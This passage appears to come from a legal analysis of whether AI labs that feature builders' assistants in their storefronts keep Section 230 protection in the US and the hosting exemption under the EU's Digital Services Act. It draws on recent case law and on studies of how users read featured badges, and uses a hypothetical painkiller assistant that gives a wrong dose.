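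The step from the First Amendment to Section 230 is the weakest part of the argument. A choice can be the chooser's own protected speech even when someone else created the material, as when an editor selects poems for an anthology. Section 230 protects services when they act as publishers, and choosing material is a large part of publishing. Goldman asks why Congress would have passed the statute if a service lost Section 230 protection whenever the First Amendment also applied. He adds that the *Moody* majority never mentioned Section 230.

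*Patterson v. Meta* (2025), a New York appeals court case, arose from the 2022 mass shooting at a Buffalo supermarket. The majority held that recommending content is both publishing activity under Section 230 and an editorial decision protected by the First Amendment, according to Cahill's *N.Y. Appellate Court Holds That Section 230 and First Amendment Protect Social* (2025).

A more careful argument for the result in *Anderson* is that a platform that recommends a video adds its own message, roughly "this will interest you". Nylah's mother made this argument, according to the opinion text in Pospis Law's *3d Circuit Permits Lawsuit Against TikTok to Proceed; Section 230 Ruled Inapplicable*. Judge Robert Katzmann made a similar argument about Facebook's friend suggestions in a 2019 dissent. *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* (McBrien,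 2024) also accepts the outcome but rejects the majority's reasoning.

The difficulty with this version is that the message itself may be harmless. The stunt in the video endangered Nylah, and the prediction that she would watch it may have been accurate. Her mother could answer that negligence doesn't require a false statement, because showing a ten-year-old a dangerous stunt can be careless however interested she is. But her complaint would then be that TikTok should have chosen different videos, which again raises the question of whether choosing videos counts as publishing them.

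The majority also limited its ruling in a footnote. It said the recommendation did not depend on "any specific user input", and that TikTok might have looked more like a repository of other people's content if Nylah had found the video by searching. Goldman objects that the feed does depend on what each user does, and that search results come from an algorithm too. The distinction between recommendation and search is unclear, but it matters for a lab whose chatbot suggests plugins in answer to a question.

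The *Anderson* majority acknowledged that its holding might depart from decisions in seven other federal circuits. The court in *M.P.* later reached the opposite conclusion, and the Supreme Court declined to hear that case. The Supreme Court had considered the question of recommendations in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, but sent the case back without answering the question.

Congress could settle the matter. In November 2025, Senators John Curtis and Mark Kelly introduced the Algorithm Accountability Act, which would require social media platforms to take reasonable care that their recommendation algorithms don't cause foreseeable physical injury. It would also remove Section 230 as a defence to claims over such injuries, but it might not cover an assistant storefront. A bill from Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin would repeal Section 230 after two years. Any bill still pending when this Congress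 ends in January 2027 will lapse.

### Casino apps and the difference between promotion and payment

Lawsuits over casino-style games have directly raised the question of whether app stores are liable for apps they promote. In these games, players bet virtual chips on simulated slot machines and can buy more chips with real money, but they can never cash out. One plaintiff estimates that he spent $220,000. The players sued Apple, Google and Meta, whose stores offer the games, arguing that the games are illegal gambling.

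In 2022, Davila, the same judge who later ruled on the California law, held that Section 230 barred the claims that the stores had promoted the games and that they had helped developers keep players spending, but not the claim that they had processed payments for chips and taken 30%. According to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Punts On Online Gamblers' Suits Against Tech Platforms*, he saw the payment allegations as resting on the stores' "own bad acts". The Ninth Circuit dismissed the first appeal on procedural grounds, so no appeals court has reviewed his ruling on promotion in this case.

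Davila ruled in a second order, *In Re* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, that Section 230 did not bar the payment claims. He applied a test from a recent Ninth Circuit case, *Calise v. Meta*. Under that test, Section 230 bars a claim if the legal duty comes from the company's role as a publisher or would force the company to monitor other people's content.

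Processing payments passed both tests. PayPal, which isn't a publisher, would have the same duty not to handle illegal bets. The stores could also comply without reviewing any games, by letting developers use outside payment companies. They might lose a lot of commission revenue that way, but Davila held that monitoring isn't necessary just because it is the more profitable way to comply.

The companies have appealed again. According to EPIC, a privacy organisation that supports the players, the companies argue that their payment systems are neutral tools because every app can use them. The appeal was still pending in July 2026, when Iorio, McBrien and Davis (2026) filed EPIC's *Brief of the Electronic Privacy Information Center as Amicus Curiae*.

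If this approach holds up, Section 230 could protect a lab for featuring a builder's assistant, but the lab could still be liable for taking a share of the assistant's sales. OpenAI's plan was to pay GPT builders by usage, which is very different from Apple's commission on sales. A lab that sold a builder's services inside the chat window and kept a percentage would be closer to Apple, whether or not the assistant was on the front page.

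The monitoring question also makes it harder for the injured man to argue that the lab should have kept checking the answers from the painkiller assistant's plugin after the publisher's server changed. If the dangerous figure is the publisher's information, a duty to keep checking looks very much like a duty to monitor third-party content.

### Suing over the design instead

People harmed online have increasingly avoided Section 230 by suing over how a service works. These suits follow *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), which concerned a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The plaintiffs alleged that the filter and the app's rewards together encouraged dangerous driving. The Ninth Circuit let the claim proceed because Snap's duty to design a reasonably safe product had nothing to do with publishing anyone's messages.

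In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury applied similar thinking to Instagram and YouTube. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified in court papers as K.G.M., said she had become addicted to both as a child and blamed features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and recommendations. The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent, assigned Meta 70% of the responsibility, and awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, according to The Race to the Bottom's *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. The vote on negligence and harm was 10–2, according to Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million*.

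SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that Judge Carolyn Kuhl removed the product liability claims before trial because she considered social media a service. The jury therefore did not decide whether either platform was a defective product. The federal judge handling similar lawsuits has held that particular features can count as products, and California courts have split over Snapchat.

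Meta argued that Section 230 should have ended the case because K.G.M. was addicted to other people's content. Kuhl rejected this argument in June. According to The American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026), she found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content" and noted that she had repeatedly told the jury not to consider content. Twin Cities News Talk's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reports that both companies have appealed. The outcome matters beyond this case because there are more than 3,300 similar lawsuits in California's state courts and about 2,400 in federal court.

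The verdict is less threatening to a lab that features assistants than it may seem. Before trial, Kuhl distinguished endless scroll from a publisher's choice of what to put in a compilation (quoted in Product Law Perspective, 2026), and a featured list is that kind of compilation. The man who took too much paracetamol also can't argue that he would have been harmed whatever the content, because his complaint is entirely about the wrong number. Just calling a publishing feature a design defect doesn't save a claim either. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred a product claim over features that were part of the app's role in publishing users' content.

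R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* argues for keeping it that way and for requiring plaintiffs to identify a design choice that is harmful in itself. Otherwise, anyone could get around Section 230 by calling a ranking "defective". That limit is reasonable but hard to apply to recommendations, which affect both how long people stay and what they see. A storefront could still have defects of the first sort. For example, if a lab repeatedly sent children late-night notifications to return to companion assistants, a plaintiff could challenge the notifications without relying on anything the assistants said.

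### What the injured person still has to prove

Without Section 230, a lab has to defend itself under ordinary law, and it may well win. Four years after ruling that the statute didn't protect Roommates.com's menus, the Ninth Circuit decided the case in the company's favor, holding that the housing discrimination law didn't apply to choosing a housemate. The casino plaintiffs have also had trouble, because several of the state laws they rely on let gamblers recover money only from the "winner". The court in Davila held that a store that takes a fixed commission hasn't won anything, because it never risked money on the game.

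A negligence plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take that care and so caused the injury. Duty is a serious obstacle for anyone suing over information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate what they had picked and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher had no duty to investigate whether the book was accurate. If a publisher doesn't have to check a book it sells under its own name, it is difficult to argue that a lab must check a builder's dosage table simply because it featured the assistant. A lab has more control over an assistant it runs than a bookseller has over a book, but it has that control over every assistant in the storefront, whether or not it features them.

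To show a breach, the man would need evidence of what careful selection involves. A lab would look careless if it put a medical assistant on its front page without asking it any dosage questions, particularly if users had already reported wrong answers. It would look much less careless if its staff had tested the assistant while the server was still returning 4 grams.

In the latest major case, New York's highest court dismissed the Buffalo lawsuits by four votes to three on 23 November 2026. As Goldman (2026) explains in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, the majority dismissed the claims against Meta, Google and Reddit on causation. It held that the gunman's actions were too extraordinary to be a foreseeable result of how those companies had designed their platforms, and didn't decide whether Section 230 protected them. For Discord, Amazon,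 Twitch and 4chan, it upheld the dismissal under Section 230 because the plaintiffs hadn't identified what made those services addictive.

The causation ruling gives a lab little help against a claim by the man with the bad back. No crime came between the assistant's answer and his injury, and a lab would expect someone who asks for a dose to take it. The majority also stressed that the platforms' features had allegedly harmed the gunman, not the people suing.

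He would still have to connect his injury to the featuring, not just to the wrong answer. If he would have searched for a painkiller assistant and opened the same one anyway, its place on the main page made no difference. The lab's logs might record how he reached it.

Even a lab that expects to win may now spend longer in court. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Masnick and Beadon's *section 230*, a collection of Techdirt posts, includes a critique arguing that the statute's main value was ending weak cases at the start. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026) note in *USA Trends and Developments* that defendants in design cases can have to hand over internal tests and risk assessments even if they later win on the law. A lab could have to hand over records of why it featured an assistant and what its staff knew.

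### Staff picks, popularity charts and personalised suggestions

The table shows how each approach would treat a lab that features an assistant containing a builder's false information.

| Approach | Staff pick | Popularity chart | Personalised suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bookshop rule (*Cubby*), if Section 230 didn't apply** | Liability possible if staff knew or had reason to know of the error | Knowledge unlikely before a complaint | Knowledge unlikely before a complaint |
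| **Selection cases (*Batzel*, *Jones*, *M.P.*)** | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| ***Anderson*** | Probably not protected | Unclear | Depends on whether it resembles a feed or a search result |
| **Material contribution (*Roommates.com*)** | Protected unless the lab helped make the content unlawful | Same | Same |
| **Design claims (*Lemmon*, K.G.M.)** | Weak | Weak | Possible if the way it prompts users is harmful whatever it suggests |

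Courts disagree most about staff picks. In *Batzel* the Ninth Circuit protected a person who had read an email and decided to publish it, but the reasoning in *Anderson* applies more easily to a deliberate human choice than to TikTok's algorithm. Staff picks also carry a practical risk that charts don't, because someone at the lab has presumably opened the assistant. If the bookshop rule returned, the lab would find it harder to say it had no reason to know about an obvious error.

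A popularity chart reflects less of the lab's own view of an assistant. The lab chooses what to count, but users' activity determines the order, and everyone sees the same list. Under *Anderson*, one could argue either that the chart is the lab's own compilation or that it only reports what users have done. Ordinary law favours the lab too. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that platforms had aided a terrorist attack by recommending Islamic State content, partly because their algorithms treated that content like any other. A lab could make the same argument about a chart that counts every assistant's users in the same way, but not about a list its employees picked by hand.

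The personalised suggestion is the hardest to classify. Suppose the man asks ChatGPT about back pain, and it suggests the painkiller assistant, which he has never heard of. Because he typed a question, the suggestion responds to specific user input, which Nylah Anderson's feed allegedly did not. But he was asking about his back and hadn't searched for an assistant, so the lab still decided to show him this one. If its model also introduces the assistant as a reliable source of dosage advice, the lab has done more than select the builder's content, because its own model wrote that description.

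## When promotion ends a host's protection in the European Union

Most US courts treat choosing other people's content as part of the publishing that Section 230 protects. EU law starts from nearly the opposite idea, protecting hosts that stay out of their users' content. A lab that selects and promotes some builders' assistants may therefore lose the hosting exemption for those assistants. Two court rulings in the summer of 2026 made this more likely, although both interpreted a law that predates the DSA.

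### How the exemption works

Article 6 of the DSA covers information that a user provides and that the host stores at the user's request. Builders count as users because they publish their assistants through the lab's service.

To keep its protection, a host must not have actual knowledge of illegal content. Where someone claims damages, the host also loses protection if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, asked whether a diligent business would have recognised the illegality from those facts. A host doesn't lose protection just because it knows generally that some of its users break the law.

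A host that finds out can still keep the exemption if it promptly removes the content or disables access to it. In *Zeran*, by contrast, the US judges held that a complaint doesn't end a host's protection. Suppose a pharmacist writes to the lab that the painkiller assistant's table gives a daily limit of 6 grams instead of 4. In the EU, the lab would risk losing the exemption if it ignored the letter. Moving the assistant off the main page probably wouldn't be enough either, because people could still find it by searching.

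But a wrong dose isn't automatically illegal content. The DSA defines illegal content as information that doesn't comply with EU law or the law of a member state, and a carelessly made table doesn't necessarily break any law. The lab could argue that it knew about an error but not about illegal content.

The exemption applies only if the company is a neutral host, meaning that its role is technical, automatic and passive. A company doesn't qualify if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of the content or control over it.

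A court therefore considers a company's knowledge twice. To decide whether the company is a neutral host, it asks how familiar the company's own activities have made it with the content. If the company qualifies, the court then asks whether it knew that a particular item was illegal. Failing the first test is worse, because the company can't restore its protection by removing the item quickly.

### The parts of an assistant that a lab can host

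Lorente and Gardhouse's argument about stored custom GPTs works well for everything a builder uploads, but plugins are harder to classify. When a plugin fetches a figure from the builder's server during a conversation, the lab receives the figure, gives it to the model and may keep it in the user's chat history. It is unclear whether the lab stores the figure at the builder's request.

If other courts follow the Munich court's reasoning, the generated answer falls outside the exemption. Anything the lab itself writes about an assistant, such as a badge or a blurb on the main page, also falls outside it, because Recital 18 in the DSA's explanatory preamble excludes information that a provider develops under its own editorial responsibility.

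The law firm Dreyfus recommends examining each feature of a platform separately instead of giving the whole platform a single status. For the painkiller assistant, the exemption matters most when the publisher typed the wrong limit into its file.

### What eBay promoted

*L'Oréal v eBay* is the main authority for the idea that promotion can end the exemption. L'Oréal sued eBay over sellers who offered counterfeits, free samples not meant for sale, and products L'Oréal had intended for markets outside Europe.

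eBay promoted offers in two ways. It helped some sellers to improve their listings, set up online shops and increase their sales. It also bought brand names as keywords on Google. Someone who searched for Shu Uemura, one of L'Oréal's cosmetics brands, could see an eBay advertisement that linked to offers for those products.

The judges held that eBay didn't lose the exemption just by storing offers, setting the terms of its service, charging for it and giving customers general information. It would lose the exemption if it had helped by optimising how particular offers were presented or by "promoting those offers". It would then no longer be neutral between the seller and potential buyers. It would lose the exemption only for the offers it had helped with, not for the whole marketplace.

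The judges left it to the English court to decide whether eBay had played an active role, and they didn't say which of its practices would qualify. The Google advertisements might not, because they led to whatever offers matched a brand name, and eBay needn't have looked at any of them. Helping a particular seller present its goods is a clearer example, and it is closer to what a lab does when its staff choose an assistant and write a blurb for it.

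### Whether automated recommendation implies knowledge

The CJEU considered automated recommendation in *YouTube and Cyando* (2021). A music producer had sued over recordings that users uploaded to YouTube without permission, and the publisher Elsevier had sued Cyando over books on its file-sharing service. YouTube sorted videos into categories, ranked them and recommended some to users based on what they had watched.

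The judges held that a platform doesn't gain specific knowledge of illegal content just because it automatically indexes uploads, offers a search function and recommends videos based on users' profiles or preferences. Recital 22 of the DSA now contains the same rule.

Two features of the case limit how much it helps a lab. *The hosting defence* (Cowper-Coles and Mountain, 2026) points out that the judges considered it relevant that a platform doesn't select content or view it before users upload it, which is quite different from a storefront reviewing every assistant before publication. The judges were also mainly concerned with what YouTube knew, and said much less about whether a ranking algorithm gives a platform control, a question they returned to five years later.

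### Control through an algorithm in *Coyote System*

The French company Coyote System runs a driving-assistance service whose users report roadside checks to one another. French law lets the authorities temporarily forbid such services from passing on reports about certain checks in a limited area. These checks include alcohol and drug tests and counter-terrorism operations, according to Osborne Clarke's *CJEU Grand Chamber clarifies the 'coordinated field' and hosting liability* (2026).

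Coyote argued that the ban would force it to monitor all its users' messages, and EU law doesn't allow member states to impose a general monitoring duty on hosts. France's highest administrative court asked the CJEU whether that rule prohibited the ban. The CJEU therefore had to explain when a company counts as a host.

De Bandt's *Joined cases WebGroup (C-188/24) and Coyote (C-190/24)* explains that Coyote's software pooled users' reports, filtered out those whose reliability other evidence hadn't confirmed, and generated traffic information for other drivers. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court before it rules, concluded in a non-binding 2025 opinion that Coyote wasn't a host. The CJEU reports his view that the software turned users' data into "a new information layer".

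On 16 June 2026, the CJEU's Grand Chamber, the larger panel that hears its most important cases, took a broader approach, holding that either knowledge or control is enough to lose the exemption. A company can use the rules it builds into its algorithm to control information that none of its employees has seen.

According to the judges, a company can remain a host if its algorithm only categorises and indexes information to make it easier to find. But the company has control if the algorithm determines "under what conditions, how and in which order of priority" information is or isn't broadcast, and does so in the interest of the company or its service.

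This test can cover algorithms that promote some items and demote others, because both change the order of priority. According to ACA-Europe's *Monthly Case Law Digest* (2026), once the algorithm sets the conditions in advance, it doesn't matter whether the company also intervenes to promote, change or delete particular information.

The CJEU's press release, *Information society services* (2026), leaves out the condition that the algorithm must serve the company's interest, but the court's restatement of the test a month later includes it. The condition may not exclude much, since almost any ranking that keeps people using a storefront serves the company's interest. It could protect a list that the user chooses to sort by name or date.

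Lawyers disagree about how much this changes. Linklaters' *The end of the hosting defence as we know it* says the ruling removes the defence "in all but the most limited situations". Matheson's *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms* argues that *YouTube and Cyando* still applies, since the CJEU cited it with approval, and that a platform can make basic recommendations and still be neutral. The digital rights organisation EFF thinks the wording goes too far, because every host has some control over its users' content, and if that alone were the test, the exemption would protect little. EFF would ask whether the company has made the content its own, not whether it decides how the content appears.

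The facts support a narrower reading. Coyote's software decided whether a report reached other drivers at all and combined reports into something new, while a feed that only changes the order of videos does neither. The judges also didn't need to discuss control to decide whether France could impose the ban. They held that even a host could be required to comply, because the forbidden reports were specific enough for software to block without the company examining every message. They left the French court to decide whether Coyote's algorithm gave the company control.

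One weakness of the narrower reading is that the judges described the test in general terms and didn't rely on the "new information layer" that Szpunar had emphasised. They then repeated the test in full in a case about YouTube.

### Whether the ruling applies under the DSA

*Coyote System* interprets the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, whose hosting rules the DSA has replaced. The DSA's exemption has almost the same wording, and recital 18 also excludes companies whose active role gives them knowledge or control. In *Algorithmic control over user uploads can remove hosting safe harbour* (2026), Simkins therefore expects the distinction between passive hosting and control to stay central.

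There are reasons for doubt. Osborne Clarke points to a 2025 judgment against the fashion retailer Zalando by the General Court, the EU's second-highest court. The court held that earlier case law on who counts as an intermediary under the directive doesn't carry over to the DSA, which has its own liability regime. The DSA also directly regulates hosts' use of recommendation systems, which suggests that a service can use one and still be a host.

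The DSA's legislative history supports the same conclusion. EFF, which lobbied on the law, reports that negotiators rejected proposals to deny the exemption to platforms that optimise, classify, organise or otherwise promote content. But even EFF thinks the CJEU would probably have reached the same result under the DSA.

The test will probably carry over in some form, since the two texts are so similar. Recital 22 doesn't rule that out, because it deals with whether recommendations give a platform knowledge, while the *Coyote* judges based their test on control. A court could follow both by holding that a platform's recommendations don't give it knowledge of illegal content but can still show that it isn't neutral.

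### Checking creators before a partnership

A month after *Coyote System*, the CJEU decided a case about what a platform learns when it chooses business partners. AGCOM, Italy's communications regulator, had fined Google €750,000 in 2022 because videos on five YouTube channels promoted gambling sites in breach of Italian law, and had ordered it to remove 630 videos.

The channels belonged to the YouTube Partner Programme, in which Google shares advertising revenue with creators. Creators need enough subscribers and viewing hours to join. The CJEU (2026) explains that before signing an agreement, Google also reviewed the videos' content, the channel's theme, the most viewed or newest videos, and metadata such as titles and descriptions. It didn't watch everything on the channel.

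An Italian court had ruled that Google was a host and could rely on the exemption. On 16 July 2026, the CJEU disagreed in *AGCOM v Google*, which kanzlei.biz's *EuGH* (2026) reprints. This time the judges based their decision on what Google knew. Google gained specific knowledge of a channel's "essential content" by examining its main theme, its top or newest videos, or its metadata. It didn't matter whether people or software did the examining, or that Google wanted to check whether creators followed its rules.

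The judges explained that a platform remains a host if it comes across an illegal video by chance or if someone else reports one, and that using technology to detect illegal uploads doesn't make its role active. But Google's partnership checks went beyond the standard checks it applied to every video and also covered originality and quality.

EFF criticises the judges for inferring too quickly from an eligibility review that the host had specific knowledge of illegal content. That criticism is weaker here than it would be in other cases, because someone who looks at a gambling channel's theme and most popular videos can see that it promotes gambling, and promoting gambling was the violation in Italy.

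In the painkiller example, a reviewer who reads the description and tries a few questions learns that the assistant gives advice about medicines, but may not notice that one cell in a table contains 6 instead of 4. On a strict reading of *AGCOM*, the lab would lose the exemption anyway, because it examined the assistant's essential content. A more lenient court could point out that the CJEU also found that Google "could not reasonably have been unaware" of the gambling promotions, and limit the ruling to illegality that a review would reveal.

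It is also unclear how much revenue sharing matters. The CJEU's formal answer covers a platform that both shares advertising revenue and examines a channel's content, but its reasoning depends almost entirely on the examination. OpenAI's early plan to pay GPT builders by usage would have made a comparison with YouTube's programme easier. A lab that examines assistants before featuring them but shares no revenue could argue that the ruling doesn't apply to it, but it would have to explain why not sharing revenue means it knows less about an assistant.

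### Article 7 and review before featuring

These rulings could discourage companies from checking what they host, which is the problem *Stratton Oakmont* created in the United States. *A Case Study of Judicial-Legislative Interactions* traces the problem in Europe to the CJEU's distinction between active and neutral hosts, which left companies unsure whether they could lose the exemption by conducting their own investigations.

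Lawmakers responded with Article 7 of the DSA, under which a provider doesn't lose the exemption *solely* because it voluntarily looks for illegal content or takes measures to detect and remove it, as long as it acts in good faith and with diligence. The same applies to measures it takes to comply with EU or national law.

Article 7 should cover much of a lab's ordinary review. A lab that scans every submitted assistant for fraud, illegal sexual material or stolen personal data is looking for illegal content and applies the same checks to everyone. But other checks may have a different purpose. OpenAI also checks that a plugin works as described and suits a general audience, and a plugin can fail those checks without being illegal. A lab would have to argue that these checks are part of the same safety effort or that it doesn't learn enough from them to lose its neutrality.

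The protection is much less certain for a review that decides what to feature. The criteria for the "OpenAI Verified" badge, such as quality and usefulness, resemble the originality and quality checks in *AGCOM*, and their main purpose isn't to find illegal content. The word "solely" is another difficulty, because if a lab checks an assistant and then promotes it, an injured person can argue that the promotion, not the checking, made the lab active.

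Even under Article 7, a lab keeps the exemption only if it promptly removes any illegal content its reviewers discover. Cowper-Coles and Mountain warn that the review team's knowledge effectively becomes the platform's. They advise companies to report any possible illegality found in a partnership review to the compliance team. A lab should do the same with its featuring reviews, because a note that an assistant "seems unreliable on doses" could later be used as evidence of what the lab knew.

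This gives labs an incentive to test assistants less before featuring them. Thorough testing protects users better than relying on satisfaction scores, but it also gives a claimant more evidence that the lab played an active role. A lab could reduce that risk by giving every listed assistant the same safety tests and deciding separately which ones to feature. Article 7 would then cover more of the testing, though still not the decision to promote.

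### A staff pick, a popularity list and a model's suggestion

A lab is most likely to lose the exemption for a staff pick. If employees open the painkiller assistant, judge it useful and put it on the main page with a short description, they have promoted it in the sense of *L'Oréal* and probably know its essential content in the sense of *AGCOM*. The lab might have a stronger case for the exemption if staff chose the assistant from usage figures without opening it, because they would know less about its content. But the lab would still have promoted a particular builder's product.

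A popularity list is easier to defend. If the lab sorts assistants by how many people open each one, it learns nothing about their content, and under *YouTube and Cyando* an automatic ranking doesn't imply specific knowledge. The lab does set the order of priority, which *Coyote System* treats as part of control. But users can still find and use assistants that aren't on the list by browsing or searching, so a court that reads *Coyote* narrowly would probably see the list as a way of organising the storefront.

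That argument depends on how the rest of the storefront works. Plugins outside the main pages of OpenAI's directory are hard to find, so a formula that chose the plugins for the main pages would largely determine which ones most people see. Such a formula would be closer to Coyote's filter than a simple ranking by number of users is.

Under recital 22, when ChatGPT automatically suggests a plugin mid-conversation based on the user's preferences, the suggestion doesn't show that the lab knew of anything illegal. Control is a bigger problem for the lab, because its system determines whether and when to suggest a plugin and which one, then shows that choice to one person. This fits the wording of the *Coyote* test better than a popularity list does. If the model also writes its own introduction to the plugin, it adds information the builder never supplied, much as Coyote's software turned drivers'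 reports into traffic information.

The lab could argue, as it could under *Anderson*, that suggesting an assistant is only a form of search. That argument is more convincing when someone asks for a painkiller assistant than when the man with the bad back only mentions his pain.

The way a lab loses the exemption also affects how many assistants it is exposed for. Under *L'Oréal*, a company that promotes particular offers loses protection for those offers, so a lab with a dozen staff picks would be exposed for those dozen assistants. If a court finds that the lab exercises control through an algorithm, the lab could lose protection for everything the algorithm ranks or filters. An automated system might be less likely than a staff pick to end the exemption, but if it did, the lab could be exposed for many more assistants.

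A lab that loses its status as a host also loses the protection against general monitoring duties, now in Article 8 of the DSA. Matheson explains that this protection depends on the company remaining a neutral intermediary. Without it, a member state could have more freedom to require the lab to monitor what its featured assistants tell people.

### What happens after the exemption is lost

A lab that loses the exemption isn't automatically liable. Under Recital 17 of the DSA, the exemptions only determine when a provider *cannot* be held liable, so an injured person still needs a rule of EU or national law that makes the lab responsible. Depending on the country and the claim, that person may have to prove that the lab was at fault and that its conduct caused the harm. The builder may be liable instead of the lab or together with it.

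Courts and authorities can still order a host that keeps the exemption to stop or prevent a particular violation. In *Russmedia* (2025), the CJEU held that an online marketplace couldn't use the exemption to avoid its duties under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. If a builder uploads a file of patients' names, the lab may have duties concerning that data whether or not it features the assistant. Article 6(3) also removes the exemption for some consumer-law claims when a marketplace leads people to think it is the seller.

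The hardest part for the man who took too much paracetamol may be finding a suitable legal claim. In 2021, the CJEU ruled on the case of an Austrian reader who suffered a toxic skin reaction after following a newspaper column's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours. The column should have said minutes. The judges held that the wrong advice didn't make the printed newspaper a defective product under the EU's 1985 product liability rules, but they left open claims under other national rules, such as those on negligence. A court could treat an assistant that calculates a dose for each user differently from a newspaper. If it didn't, the man would have to show that the lab itself had been careless, and the best evidence might be what its staff did or failed to do before they put the assistant on the main page.

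## What users take a featured label to mean

A claim over the painkiller assistant may depend both on what the lab's staff did before featuring it and on what the man with the bad back thought they had done. He may have assumed that experts had tested every assistant on the main page, or only that many people used this one. Studies of app stores, shopping sites, social media and voice assistants give some idea of what people assume.

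### Four beliefs a label can produce

A user who finds an assistant on the main page may believe that it is popular, that it is good, that someone has checked it for safety, or that the provider made it. Someone can hold several of these beliefs at once, but each supports a different duty for the provider.

| Belief | What would make it false | Duty it supports |
|---|---|---|
| **Popular** | Few people use the assistant, or fake accounts inflated the count | Count use honestly |
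| **Good** | The lab chose it for some other reason, such as payment | Choose by the criteria the lab has announced |
| **Checked for safety** | Nobody tested it for dangerous answers | Check with care, or avoid suggesting that anyone did |
| **Made by the lab** | An outside builder configured it | Make the builder's identity clear, or answer for the assistant as the lab's own |

The man's complaint against the lab is weak if he took the label to mean that the assistant was popular. If thousands of people did use it, the lab told him the truth, even though the dose was wrong. "Good" is vaguer, although most people would probably expect a good medical assistant to be accurate. His complaint is stronger if he believed someone had checked the assistant, because the lab either did that or didn't. If he thought the lab had made the assistant, he may have trusted it as much as he trusts the lab.

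If people assume that a lab checks everything in its storefront, featuring one assistant adds little to that assumption. So to show that featuring changes what people believe, researchers have to compare a featured item with one that is only listed.

### Popular or good: what badges do to sales

Most of the field evidence measures sales or downloads rather than users' beliefs. When Apple featured an app in the App Store, downloads rose by around 25% for most apps and by as much as 140% for games, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Download Boost for Featured Apps is Dropping Fast* (2016). The analytics firm App Annie produced the figures from more than 3,000 cases in five countries.

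These increases in downloads don't show that people thought the apps were safe, or even good, because featuring also makes an app easier to find. Suppose 10,000 people see an app each week and 1 in 100 installs it. If featuring it on the front page means 30,000 people see it, weekly downloads rise from 100 to 300 even if nobody thinks better of the app. A rise in the share of viewers who install it would be better evidence that featuring changed their opinion, but wouldn't show whether they installed it because they thought it was safe, because they thought it was good, or for some other reason.

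The same problem affects labels that make a specific claim. In *The Impact of Sustainability Programs on Consumer Purchase Behavior* (2025), Proserpio, Goli and colleagues, several of whom work at Amazon, studied about 45,000 products on the site. They estimate that a product's sales rose 13.3% when it joined Climate Pledge Friendly, Amazon's programme for goods with sustainability certifications. But Amazon created the programme partly to help customers discover such goods, so some of the increase may come from prominence rather than the label's meaning.

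*The Value of Platform Endorsement* (Bairathi, Zhang and Lambrecht, 2024) comes closest to isolating the effect of a badge. It analyses an experiment that a large freelance marketplace ran for 27 days in 2019 with 598,772 users. An algorithm used prices, ratings and past orders to pick out high-quality services, such as translation or graphic design. The marketplace showed a badge on these services to a random half of users and hid it from the rest. Both groups got search results in the same order, so the badge was the only difference.

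Among users whose searches returned an eligible service, the badge raised clicks on endorsed services by 25.0% and orders by 40.6%. Prominence in the search results can't explain these increases. People evidently took the badge to mean something favourable, or at least noticed the service more because of it.

Orders for services without a badge also rose, by 2.2%. There were so many of these services that they accounted for two-thirds of the extra orders. Users who had seen a badge in one category later clicked and ordered more in other categories where they saw none. Bairathi and colleagues reasonably conclude from the browsing data that the badge made people think better of the whole marketplace, though nobody asked the users. If assistant storefronts work the same way, featuring a few good assistants could increase trust in others that the lab has never looked at closely.

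A single bad experience might similarly affect how users judge other assistants. Bairathi and colleagues cite earlier research on eBay and Airbnb in which buyers judged all of a site's sellers by their experience with a few.

The effect of the "Amazon's Choice" badge is harder to separate from the qualities of the products that receive it. *How Platform Endorsement Shapes Consumer Search and Choice in Online Retail* (Lill, Gallitz and colleagues, 2026) audited more than 200,000 search results over 50 days and found the badge on about 1.3% of products. These products tended to be cheaper and better rated, and Amazon was more likely to sell or ship them itself. The researchers then used a browser extension to hide or move the badge while people shopped on the real site.

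When the badge was shown, people were 15.8 percentage points more likely to click on an endorsed product than on others, according to *The Power of the Badge*, a blog summary of the study. When the extension hid the badge or moved it to another product, 53% of that advantage remained, so roughly half of it came from something other than the badge, such as price or search position. Lill and colleagues caution that their estimates of the badge's effect are uncertain.

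An Amazon spokesperson told the trade publication Modern Retail that the badge highlights "products we think customers may like" (*'They don't have as much value'*, 2021). That is a claim about quality or taste, not safety. Shoppers might still read more into the badge, but sales figures can't show whether they do. Buying a product or opening an assistant also doesn't show how much someone relies on it. The man could have opened the painkiller assistant because of its badge and still checked the dose on the packet.

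### Whether people think app stores check for safety

Surveys measure beliefs about safety more directly, but mostly for whole app stores. *Security awareness in smartphone platforms* surveyed people who download from official stores and found that most trusted the store and disregarded security when choosing and installing apps.

A more recent survey found users less confident. *Consumer Survey on App Stores, Internet of Things (IoT), and Connected Places* (Kennedy, Head and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 3,796 UK adults whom YouGov polled for the government in 2023. When asked whether security and privacy features are already built into an app before it reaches the store, 47% said yes, 13% said no and 40% didn't know. On whether store operators take appropriate steps to protect users, 58% said they didn't know what steps the operators take.

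The 47% figure is an imperfect measure of belief in vetting, because someone could think that developers build in security features without thinking that Apple or Google tests them. The number of "don't know" answers suggests that many people have no settled view of what a store does. A lab couldn't assume either that its users expect every assistant to have been tested or that they expect no testing.

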